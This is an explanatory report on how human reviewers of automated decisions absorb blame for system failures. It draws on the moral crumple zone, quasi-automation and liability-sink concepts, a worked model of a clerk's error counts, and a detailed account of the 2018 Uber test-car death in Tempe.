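# The human in the loop as a moral shield: how responsibility for algorithmic decisions can add to workers' burden

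## What is a human in the loop, and how can one serve as a moral shield?

A human in the loop is a person who must review, approve or be able to change an automated system's output before it takes effect. At a bank that uses software to score loan applications, for example, a branch employee has to tell a customer in person that they scored below the cut-off and won't get the loan. The customer wants to know why, but the employee can see only a score and perhaps a one-line reason. The employee had no part in choosing the software and may have no way to overturn the refusal.

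How much that employee can do depends on the role the bank gives them. If a refusal takes effect only once the employee approves it, they are *in the loop*. If refusals go out automatically but the employee monitors them and can stop one, they are *on the loop*. If nobody can stop the refusals, people are *out of the loop*, including an employee who only delivers the news, whatever their job title. People often use "human in the loop" more loosely, for anyone whose job is to monitor a system. In this report, the worker in this role is the checker, the organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and the company that built it is the developer.

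The usual reason for having a checker is human judgment. Engineers have long divided work between people and machines using lists of what each does better. Paul Fitts, who produced the best known list in 1951, thought only humans had judgment. But a deployer can also want a checker for legal reasons that have little to do with checking. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that legal rules already affect whether organisations keep people in the loop or take them out, often in problematic ways.

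### Four things people call responsibility

Suppose the loan refusal was a mistake because the software had matched the customer to a stranger's unpaid debts. Asking who is responsible then means asking at least four separate questions.

One question is who caused the outcome. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) build on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They count someone as a cause if their conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Many people pass this test, including the programmer who wrote the matching rule, the manager who bought the software, and the employee, if the refusal needed their approval. Passing it does not settle who deserves moral blame or owes legal damages. A negligence claim, for instance, also requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm of the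 kind it covers.

The fourth question is who must explain or justify the outcome, and bear the consequences if the explanation is not accepted. At the branch, this is the only one of the four that clearly falls on the employee. It comes with the job, so it is an example of what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. They propose some tests for whether such a duty is reasonable: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support the person has, and not conflict with their other duties. Asking an employee to explain a refusal that nobody has explained to them fails the third test.

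Moral blame has stricter conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two, knowledge and control, and treat each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses what he takes to be a light switch, but the button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his action but didn't know what the button would do, so blaming him seems wrong unless his ignorance was his own fault. If he ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance does not excuse him. A bank employee who skipped the training on mismatched records is in the same position as John if he ignored the sign, but an employee whom the bank never trained is not.

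Philosophers also disagree about what counts as knowing. Some say a person must have a fact consciously in mind when they act. Others think stored knowledge is enough, since otherwise people could escape blame by avoiding thinking. A checker who approves the four-hundredth file of the day out of habit, but would have spotted the error if asked, is blameless on the first view and may be blameworthy on the second.

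For a checker, control means being able to change the outcome in practice, which takes information, time, skill and permission. An override button provides only the permission. Porter and colleagues add that responsibility is often a matter of degree, so a person may bear only part of the fault.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined a term for cases where blame falls on someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone is the part of the body that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology, or as Elish puts it, "the integrity of the technological system". She allows that this can happen by accident or by intention, and she thinks it is more than ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system directs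 blame towards the operator.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's primary cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed. Then a relief valve opened to let out pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get in because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. Amid a barrage of alarms, the operators concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

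Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she focuses on the information they had. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Plant managers had put up with the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

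The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a speed reading, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

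The design of the cockpit then made recovery harder. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, so one pushed while the other pulled and neither knew. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 41 degrees (a stall begins at about 10), and the computer discarded readings that extreme as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

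French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of factors, including system feedback, training and the crew's responses. But American news outlets opened their coverage with the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in these tubes and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish's structural argument is clearest in aviation. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If an accident results from the handover itself, the pilot is formally the only component that can have malfunctioned. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Over that time, automation has taken over more of the flying, leaving pilots with less practice at the manoeuvres they need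 when it cuts out. Elish notes that automation has made air travel much safer overall, and she does not oppose it.

In April 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court overturned that judgment and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The verdict was not final, as Air France announced an appeal the same day, according to Statement's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026). The ruling does not contradict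 Elish, who was writing about press coverage and public perception, mainly in America, and left legal liability aside. But it suggests that a crumple zone need not be permanent, since the blame moved back up to the companies after 17 years.

Elish also gives a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients. A *New York Times* headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and the technicians largely escaped blame. This is a bit surprising, because one operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages and tended to ignore them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Elish gives three reasons why the technicians were mostly not blamed. The overdoses became public only after months of inquiry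 had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could not tell that anything was wrong unless patients felt pain. And the machine had not worked as its designers intended, whereas in her reading the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 had. A crumple zone is more likely, then, after a sudden, well-publicised accident with a visible person at the controls.

These conditions are plausible, but they rest on three accidents that Elish picked to illustrate a concept, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The idea is also not entirely new. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on human-AI military teams, traces it to safety research from the 1980s onwards and adds that an operator who takes the blame for a whole system's failure may suffer moral injury. A later article on AIhub extends the concept to ordinary operation, in which operators quietly correct the system's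 mistakes and the AI gets the credit for being reliable.

### Liable, but not in control

Most people who check automated decisions never see a disaster, and *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) is about people doing such routine work. Wagner calls their situation *quasi-automation*, meaning that the process is automated in all but name and a person is included as a rubber stamp. In one of his cases, software picks out air travellers from passenger records for border police to search. An EU border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Officers may in theory ignore the software's suggestion, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely, partly because the police also use each search to test and tune the system. Yet officers are personally liable for mistakes, and no comparable rule applies to the software's developers. Wagner's support for this account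 of the law is thin, since he relies on conversations with people who implement the scheme. Another case is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, but rarely has that long in an emergency.

Why keep such people at all? Part of Wagner's answer is that the deployer gains from it. Some legal safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions, so adding a person can take a system outside them, and the person becomes a "human fig-leaf". He offers seven signs of quasi-automation:

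- the checker has little time for each decision
- the checker lacks the qualifications for the task
- the checker carries a lot of legal liability if the system fails
- the checker gets little support, psychological or otherwise
- the checker has to adapt to the system rather than the reverse
- the checker cannot see all the relevant information
- the checker lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever does so

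The third sign is the most striking because it treats heavy liability as evidence that the person is there to bear it. As for the last sign, a checker who rarely disagrees with the system may be approving its decisions without scrutiny, but even a careful checker would rarely disagree with a very accurate system. The rate of disagreement therefore means little without the system's error rate.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, coined the related term *liability sink* for clinicians who absorb legal liability for recommendations they could not fully understand or control. The analogy is with a heat sink, the component that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. The main difference from Elish's concept is that a liability sink faces findings of legal fault rather than blame and a damaged reputation. The same person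 can face both, as with the operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### The opposite worry

All of these authors assume that somebody else deserved at least part of the blame. Matthias argued in 2004 that perhaps nobody does. As computer systems grow more complex and people become less able to control them or intervene, it becomes less reasonable to hold anyone responsible for what the systems do, a problem called the *responsibility gap*. In the related problem of many hands, so many people contribute to an outcome that no one can say who is responsible for which part.

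Matthias's gap concerns who deserves blame and Elish's crumple zone concerns who gets it, so they can both be right about the same accident. Elish herself describes operators absorbing responsibility where such gaps arise. The two differ over what should happen next. If the gap is real, moving blame from the checker to the deployer just replaces one unfairness with another. Porter and colleagues reject this, arguing that unless responsibility can simply disappear, it has to trace back to the people and institutions around the system. As stated, that is closer to a refusal than an argument, but the loan case gives it some support. Perhaps nobody at the bank could have foreseen this particular mismatch, but somebody decided to buy the software and let it refuse people without testing how often it confused one customer with another. That person had both knowledge and control of that decision.

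### Shielding in two directions

"Moral shield" is used here as a label for this group of ideas and means a checker whose formal role draws blame away from the deployer or developer. The term does not seem to be established in this sense. Wagner comes closest when he writes of such people's "ability to shield automated systems from liability".

A person can also use the system as a shield. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call one version of this *agency laundering*, in which someone hands an action to a technology and lets it forestall demands for an explanation when the results are bad. A manager or a whole organisation can do this, and so can a checker, in a smaller way, by blaming the system's output. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) consider overseers helped by a second system that recommends decisions or blocks dangerous ones. They warn that when the recommendation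 is wrong, this help may undermine the reason for having human oversight.

Both kinds of shielding can happen with a single loan application. The bank can tell a regulator that an employee approved the refusal, while the employee tells the customer that the computer turned them down.

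## Why could checking a machine bring more responsibility than deciding alone?

A deployer can gain from having a checker without the checker losing anything. Before the bank bought its software, the same employee may have decided on loans alone and taken the complaints about those too. So why would checking be the worse position? The argument has five steps:

1. The worker's name stays on the decision after the software arrives.
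2. The software takes over much of the judgement that goes into the decision.
3. Each case now takes less time, so the employer gives the worker more cases.
4. The choices of the managers who bought the software, and of the developers who built it, become harder to see.
5. The worker therefore answers for more and controls less.

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes civil servants and middle managers who are given software to support their decisions. They rarely have a say in whether to use it, but they usually stay responsible for what they decide with it. Their job can change from judging cases to questioning a system they only partly understand. Without extra training and support, they have less influence over the decisions but just as much responsibility for them.

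### Which steps does the evidence support?

The first four steps are empirical claims, and each is true of some workplaces and false of others.

The evidence is best for step 1, partly because legislators are writing it into law. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) collects examples from US states. A 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny someone a healthcare benefit, and a 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some human involvement. Taking part in a decision makes a person easy to identify afterwards, though it isn't quite the same as answering for it. How much the reviewer has to do varies a lot. Under some of the bills Khan found, any human review of a healthcare document frees the business from disclosing that it used AI, so even a quick look would count.

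Whether workers are accountable for decisions they don't control depends on the job. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers and found that bank staff had to explain loan decisions the software had made, a position the researchers call *accountability-authority asymmetry*. Clinicians in the study kept both the final decision and the accountability for it.

A worker who gets a recommendation on every case can still have a lot of control. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who choose an algorithm, such as politicians, from the people who apply it to individuals, such as advisers at a job centre. If the advisers can override the algorithm freely, the politicians have no control over whether it serves the purpose they chose it for. In a test on a standard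 dataset, overrides had a significant effect even when the adviser could change only a limited number of recommendations.

But that result concerns advisers who are free to use their permission. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Poland's public employment offices were allowed to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that these advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

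Step 3 has the thinnest support, although much of the argument depends on it. Adensamer and colleagues took it from two earlier reports and did not measure anyone's caseload. Two cases are suggestive, but neither includes a comparison of a worker's load before and after automation, which step 3 needs. The EDPS paper recounts that staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but their performance targets put the number of notices ahead of accuracy. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection "are on a tight schedule", according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In some jobs, the load may hardly change. For example, in a hospital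 where a fixed medical staff uses AI to help with diagnosis, the number of cases depends mostly on the number of patients.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a naval accident. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had put the ship's new navigation system in manual mode because it was prone to errors. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering control without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

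Boeing also began by blaming the pilots after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Investigators found that the flight-control software had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the US regulator about it. So designers' choices sometimes come to light, at least when 346 people have died and governments investigate, but a wrongly refused loan gets no such investigation.

Step 5 is inferred from the other steps. If the worker's name stays on each decision and the number of cases grows, the worker answers for more decisions. If the software also does more of the judging and leaves less time for each case, the worker has less control over each decision. Whether this is unfair is a moral question, which Adensamer and colleagues answer with a principle: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." The principle makes sense as a claim about how organisations should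 assign responsibility, but it is false as a description, since they often hold people responsible for things beyond their control.

### A clerk's day, before and after

Suppose a clerk decides 20 benefit claims a day, spending 24 minutes on each, and gets 5% wrong, or one a day. The office then buys software that decides the claims, and the clerk now checks and signs 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each. The software gets 2% wrong, or four a day, and the clerk catches half of those errors. If the clerk never reverses a correct decision, two wrong decisions a day now go out under the clerk's name instead of one, even though the error rate has fallen from 5% to 1%.

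Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the general formula. The number of errors that get through is

V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the number of cases, p is the share that the system gets wrong, and d is the share of those errors that the checker detects. For the clerk this is 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2. The number of errors rises whenever the caseload grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Here the caseload grew tenfold while the rate fell to a fifth, so the errors doubled. To get back to one a day, the clerk would have to catch three of the software's four errors, or sign 100 cases a day instead of 200.

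Naito adds that an organisation knows only about the errors that somebody detects. The clerk's manager sees two corrected mistakes a day, which looks like proof that the checking works. The manager learns about the two the clerk missed later, if at all, when a claimant complains about a decision the clerk signed.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. That a clerk could catch half the errors in 2.4 minutes per case is a guess, and some evidence suggests that hurrying makes people laxer. Research that Naito cites found that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, of lower average validity. The assumption that the clerk never reverses a correct decision matters even more. If the clerk wrongly reversed two of the 196 correct decisions the software makes each day, four errors would go out, as many as if nobody had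 checked.

A tenfold rise in cases is also steep. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI assistant raised the accuracy of people reviewing court cases by 6.0% and cut their time by just over 25%, compared with working without it. Someone who saves a quarter of their time can take on a third more cases, and will make no more errors in total if their error rate falls by a quarter. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of the saved time the employer fills with extra cases.

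People can now ask the clerk in the example to explain twice as many wrong decisions, but the clerk may not be more at fault. An employer who counts complaints will conclude that the clerk has got worse, even though the error rate has fallen a great deal. The clerk made the old error, but the new ones are software mistakes that the clerk failed to catch. If fault comes in degrees, two such oversights may amount to less fault than one bad decision. The clerk may not feel more responsible either. In the experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

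### Green on who stops answering

This calculation leaves out the clerk's manager. Someone chose the software, accepted a 2% error rate and set the quota of 200 cases. Green's best-known claim is about people who make such decisions.

Green surveyed 41 documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use (*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, 2022). Spatola writes that such human oversight is "quickly becoming the default answer" among US policymakers (*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, 2026).

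Green finds two flaws in these policies. People mostly can't do the checking the policies require. And because everyone assumes they can, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift responsibility to the wrong people. Agency leaders decide to adopt an algorithm and vendors design it, but the policies direct attention to the frontline worker who handled the case. Green thinks this would happen "even if human oversight were a reliable form of quality control". A clerk who caught every error would still give the office an excuse to buy error-prone software.

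Oversight also lets an agency defend an algorithm in two inconsistent ways. Austria's public employment service uses one to help decide what support job seekers get. The agency praises the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when people raise concerns, it calls it a mere "second opinion" that a person has to review.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if the score can change sentences, the court should have worried more about its quality and less about who formally issues the sentence.

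Green's main example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but thinks the chief and the vendors are more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

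This example is less clear-cut than Green suggests. If the officers knew how often the system was wrong, they had more reason to check the match, so the 96% figure counts against them as well as the chief. The example also doesn't show that an oversight policy *caused* the shift in blame, since a police chief can blame a detective without one. Green's survey can't settle this because it covers the content of policies, not who answered for errors before and after they took effect.

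Requiring a person to check a machine plausibly makes it easier to shift blame to them, because catching its mistakes was their job. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends medicines the patient shouldn't take and the nurse misses the error, the nurse gets the blame, while AI providers disclaim responsibility for what happens after they supply the system.

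### What is the person there to do?

Green looks at checkers mainly as quality control that doesn't work. Crootof and colleagues ask what else a person in the loop could be for, and list nine roles:

- **corrective:** fix errors, allow for individual circumstances or counter bias
- **resilience:** take over, or stop the system, in an emergency
- **justificatory:** give reasons for the decision
- **dignitary:** spare people the indignity of having only a machine decide about them
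- **accountability:** be the one who is liable or to blame
- **stand-in:** show that somebody has done something about the risks
- **friction:** slow things down
- **warm body:** keep a human job in existence
- **interface:** help other people deal with the system

One person often fills several of these roles, which require very different amounts of control. Someone there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone there to give reasons needs to understand how the system reached the result, but needn't be able to change it. Crootof and colleagues write that for someone there to absorb liability, "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough".

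They don't object to the accountability role as such. A physician who has real control over whether to follow the software's recommendation can fairly answer for the treatment. Without that control, the physician becomes a *liability sponge*, Elish and Tim Hwang's term for what is in effect a liability sink that also takes moral blame. But policymakers rarely specify which role they have in mind. A worker may believe the job is to correct errors when the organisation has, deliberately or not, set it up so that the worker can only absorb liability.

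This can happen without bad intentions. Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the *MABA-MABA trap*, after lists like Fitts's of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that software is fast and consistent but fails in unusual cases, while people are slow and inconsistent but flexible, so they add a person and expect the best of both. But combining the two creates a new system with its own problems. The person's new job may demand constant vigilance, which people are bad at, and the machine may work too fast for anyone to think about a case properly.

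The hypothetical clerk faces two reasonable but conflicting demands. A legislator wants a clerk for careful judgement, and the office wants software for speed. At 2.4 minutes a case, the clerk can't exercise much judgement, and signing the decisions is the only part of the old job that hasn't changed.

### The worker was accountable before too

The clerk was responsible for errors long before the software came, and officials who deal with the public have always applied rules they didn't write. A clerk who refuses a claim because a regulation requires it is defending somebody else's decision, much like the bank employee with the score. On this view, steps 1 and 4 describe office work in general.

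That is a good objection to anyone who thinks software created the problem, but it weakens steps 2 and 3 less. A clerk can read a regulation and explain it to the claimant, which is often impossible with a score. In the old job, the clerk also had 24 minutes to notice that something was wrong.

The pattern of errors changes too. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish *retail bias*, which comes from the decisions of individual people, from *wholesale bias*, which comes from applying the same automated rule to a large group. If the software misreads the payslips of seasonal workers, all four of the day's errors might fall on them, and the same could happen the next day. Because the clerk's name is on every error that slips through, an outsider would think the clerk was discriminating. Adensamer and colleagues argue that an employer can't fairly hold staff accountable for such discrimination if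 it never enabled them to examine the model and its data.

### Fewer people get a wrong decision

The software is clearly better for claimants. The office would need ten clerks to decide 200 claims a day without it, and they would make ten errors in total. One clerk using the software lets through two, so eight fewer people a day get a wrong decision. It would be strange to give that up so that a clerk is responsible for fewer errors.

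People who accept the five steps can accept all of this too, because the steps concern who answers for the remaining errors, not whether to automate. If anything, the size of the gain strengthens the clerk's complaint, because the office has saved the work of nine clerks and could easily use some of that saving to add a second clerk. If the two signed 100 claims each, both would be back to one error a day, and the office would still need eight fewer clerks than before.

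The improvement for claimants also assumes that the number of claims stays the same. If the office kept all ten clerks and took on 2,000 claims a day, 20 errors would go out instead of ten (though most of the extra claimants would still be better off if they would otherwise have had no decision). Naito is concerned with places like patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes it easy to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. AI produces the submissions there rather than the decisions, but the reviewer's position is similar to the clerk's. Naito argues that where mistakes do severe harm, the absolute number of failures is what counts, so a falling error rate is not enough.

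### Somebody to appeal to

Removing the clerk would solve the clerk's problem and might create a worse one for claimants. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for possible fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and charged them with fraud. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference, and 44% is still a terrible error rate. But after a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

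But people contesting a decision need someone who can change it. Crootof and colleagues also mention a clerk at a motor vehicle department who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk gives people somebody to complain to but no real appeal. And the person who hears an appeal doesn't have to be the one who signed the original decision. So this objection is a good reason to keep people involved and give them more power, but it doesn't justify making a powerless clerk answer for the software's errors.

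Khan reports that unions and labour advocates regard human-in-the-loop laws as vital protection against job losses, and that unions have often backed the versions that give workers more authority. A federal bill from 2025 would give healthcare workers the right to override clinical software when they judge it best for the patient. A California bill from 2026 would protect them from liability when an AI system causes harm, so a nurse could keep the job of checking the software without the legal risk.

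## Why was only the operator charged after the Uber test-car death in Tempe?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat. The software drove, and her job was to watch it and take over if it failed, so she was on the loop rather than in it. Uber had built the system and was running the tests, so it was both developer and deployer. Prosecutors charged Vasquez and decided not to charge Uber.

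The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash and found serious failings by both Vasquez and Uber (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

### What the software did

The car's radar first picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its classification:

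| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
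| 1.5 | unknown object | none, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path by combining a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following its lane, with a record of where the object had been. It discarded the record each time it reclassified the object. A few seconds of past positions would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarding them. Uber also hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators told the NTSB that they came across jaywalkers on these drives.

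With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and it was too late to steer. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber's limit was about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency because it was worried about false alarms. The worry had some basis, since a former operator told CityLab (2018) that the cars sometimes braked for steam coming out of a pothole. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause started.

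After that second, the software still couldn't prevent the crash without exceeding its braking limit, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alarm. The car therefore depended on Vasquez in an emergency, but the alarm was its first warning to her, and it came a fifth of a second before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

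The Volvo that Uber had converted had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a similar test on a closed course, and a standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber solved the radar and braking conflicts within nine months of the crash.

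### What Vasquez was doing

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and putting it in the bottom of the centre console. Her account then streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. The show was the singing contest *The Voice*, according to *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019). While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, and looked up again one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

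Vasquez told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when the radar first detected her, because the car was coming out of a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. But the car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit her, and an attentive driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The street lighting was good enough to see her, although the car's own video makes the road look much darker than it was.

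This is a narrow margin for someone who has to be ready at every moment of a shift. But Vasquez had looked away, rather than reacting slightly late while paying attention. Until then, she had everything she needed to control the car.

### A lone operator on a loop

Uber's procedures gave the operator four duties at once. She had to watch both the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, take over in an emergency, and use the tablet to report anything unusual. Reporting sometimes required her to look away from the road she was supposed to be watching.

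The route was an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Two former operators told CityLab that they worked shifts of eight to ten hours, often repeating the same loops, with one scheduled half-hour lunch break. Uber replied that operators could take extra breaks of 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed them. But one of the former operators, Ryan Kelley, said some managers had pressed him to skip breaks and cover more miles.

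The job also became harder as the software improved. In one week of March 2017, the cars averaged only 0.67 miles on a Tempe loop before a person had to intervene. One of the former operators, who had worked on the loop where Herzberg died, said that by the end he could go an hour or two without taking the wheel. "You think, maybe I could take my eyes off the road," he said. Uber had fired both men, Kelley for rolling through a stop sign (he disputes this) and the other for using his phone in a moving car. Though both had reason to resent the company, they thought Vasquez bore a lot of the blame.

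When Vasquez began her training, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it cut this to one person. A new tablet had made logging simpler, and the change let Uber put more cars on the road. Most other companies, including Zoox and Argo AI, still had two people in each car when Herzberg died, according to the Taipei Times (2018).

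Uber told CityLab that the second person had only taken notes and had never been responsible for safety. But Kelley remembered his partners watching the pavements for people about to step out, and said having company helped him stay alert. The NTSB largely agreed with Kelley, finding that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a safeguard. It would also have been difficult for the operator to watch television for 39 minutes with someone else in the car.

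The 73 uneventful loops are a better explanation for this crash than the long shifts, because they may have taught Vasquez that she could get away with streaming a show while driving. The long shifts were not to blame, since the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening. The show was already streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not drift after hours of monotony.

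### What Uber knew

Vasquez had the chance to learn the rule against phone use. Her instructors covered it in her first week, and posters beside the drivers' lounge read "It can wait", according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. But the rule was part of a larger booklet, and she had signed only a general promise to follow the company's policies.

Uber knew that operators broke the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed video from inside the cars and caught 18 of them using phones. The company's policy was to fire anyone who did this, but it fired only nine and gave the other nine more training. It rarely reviewed the video unless someone had reported a problem, so the real number of offenders was probably higher. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever looked at Vasquez's video. She had a clean disciplinary record and had won a bonus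 for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

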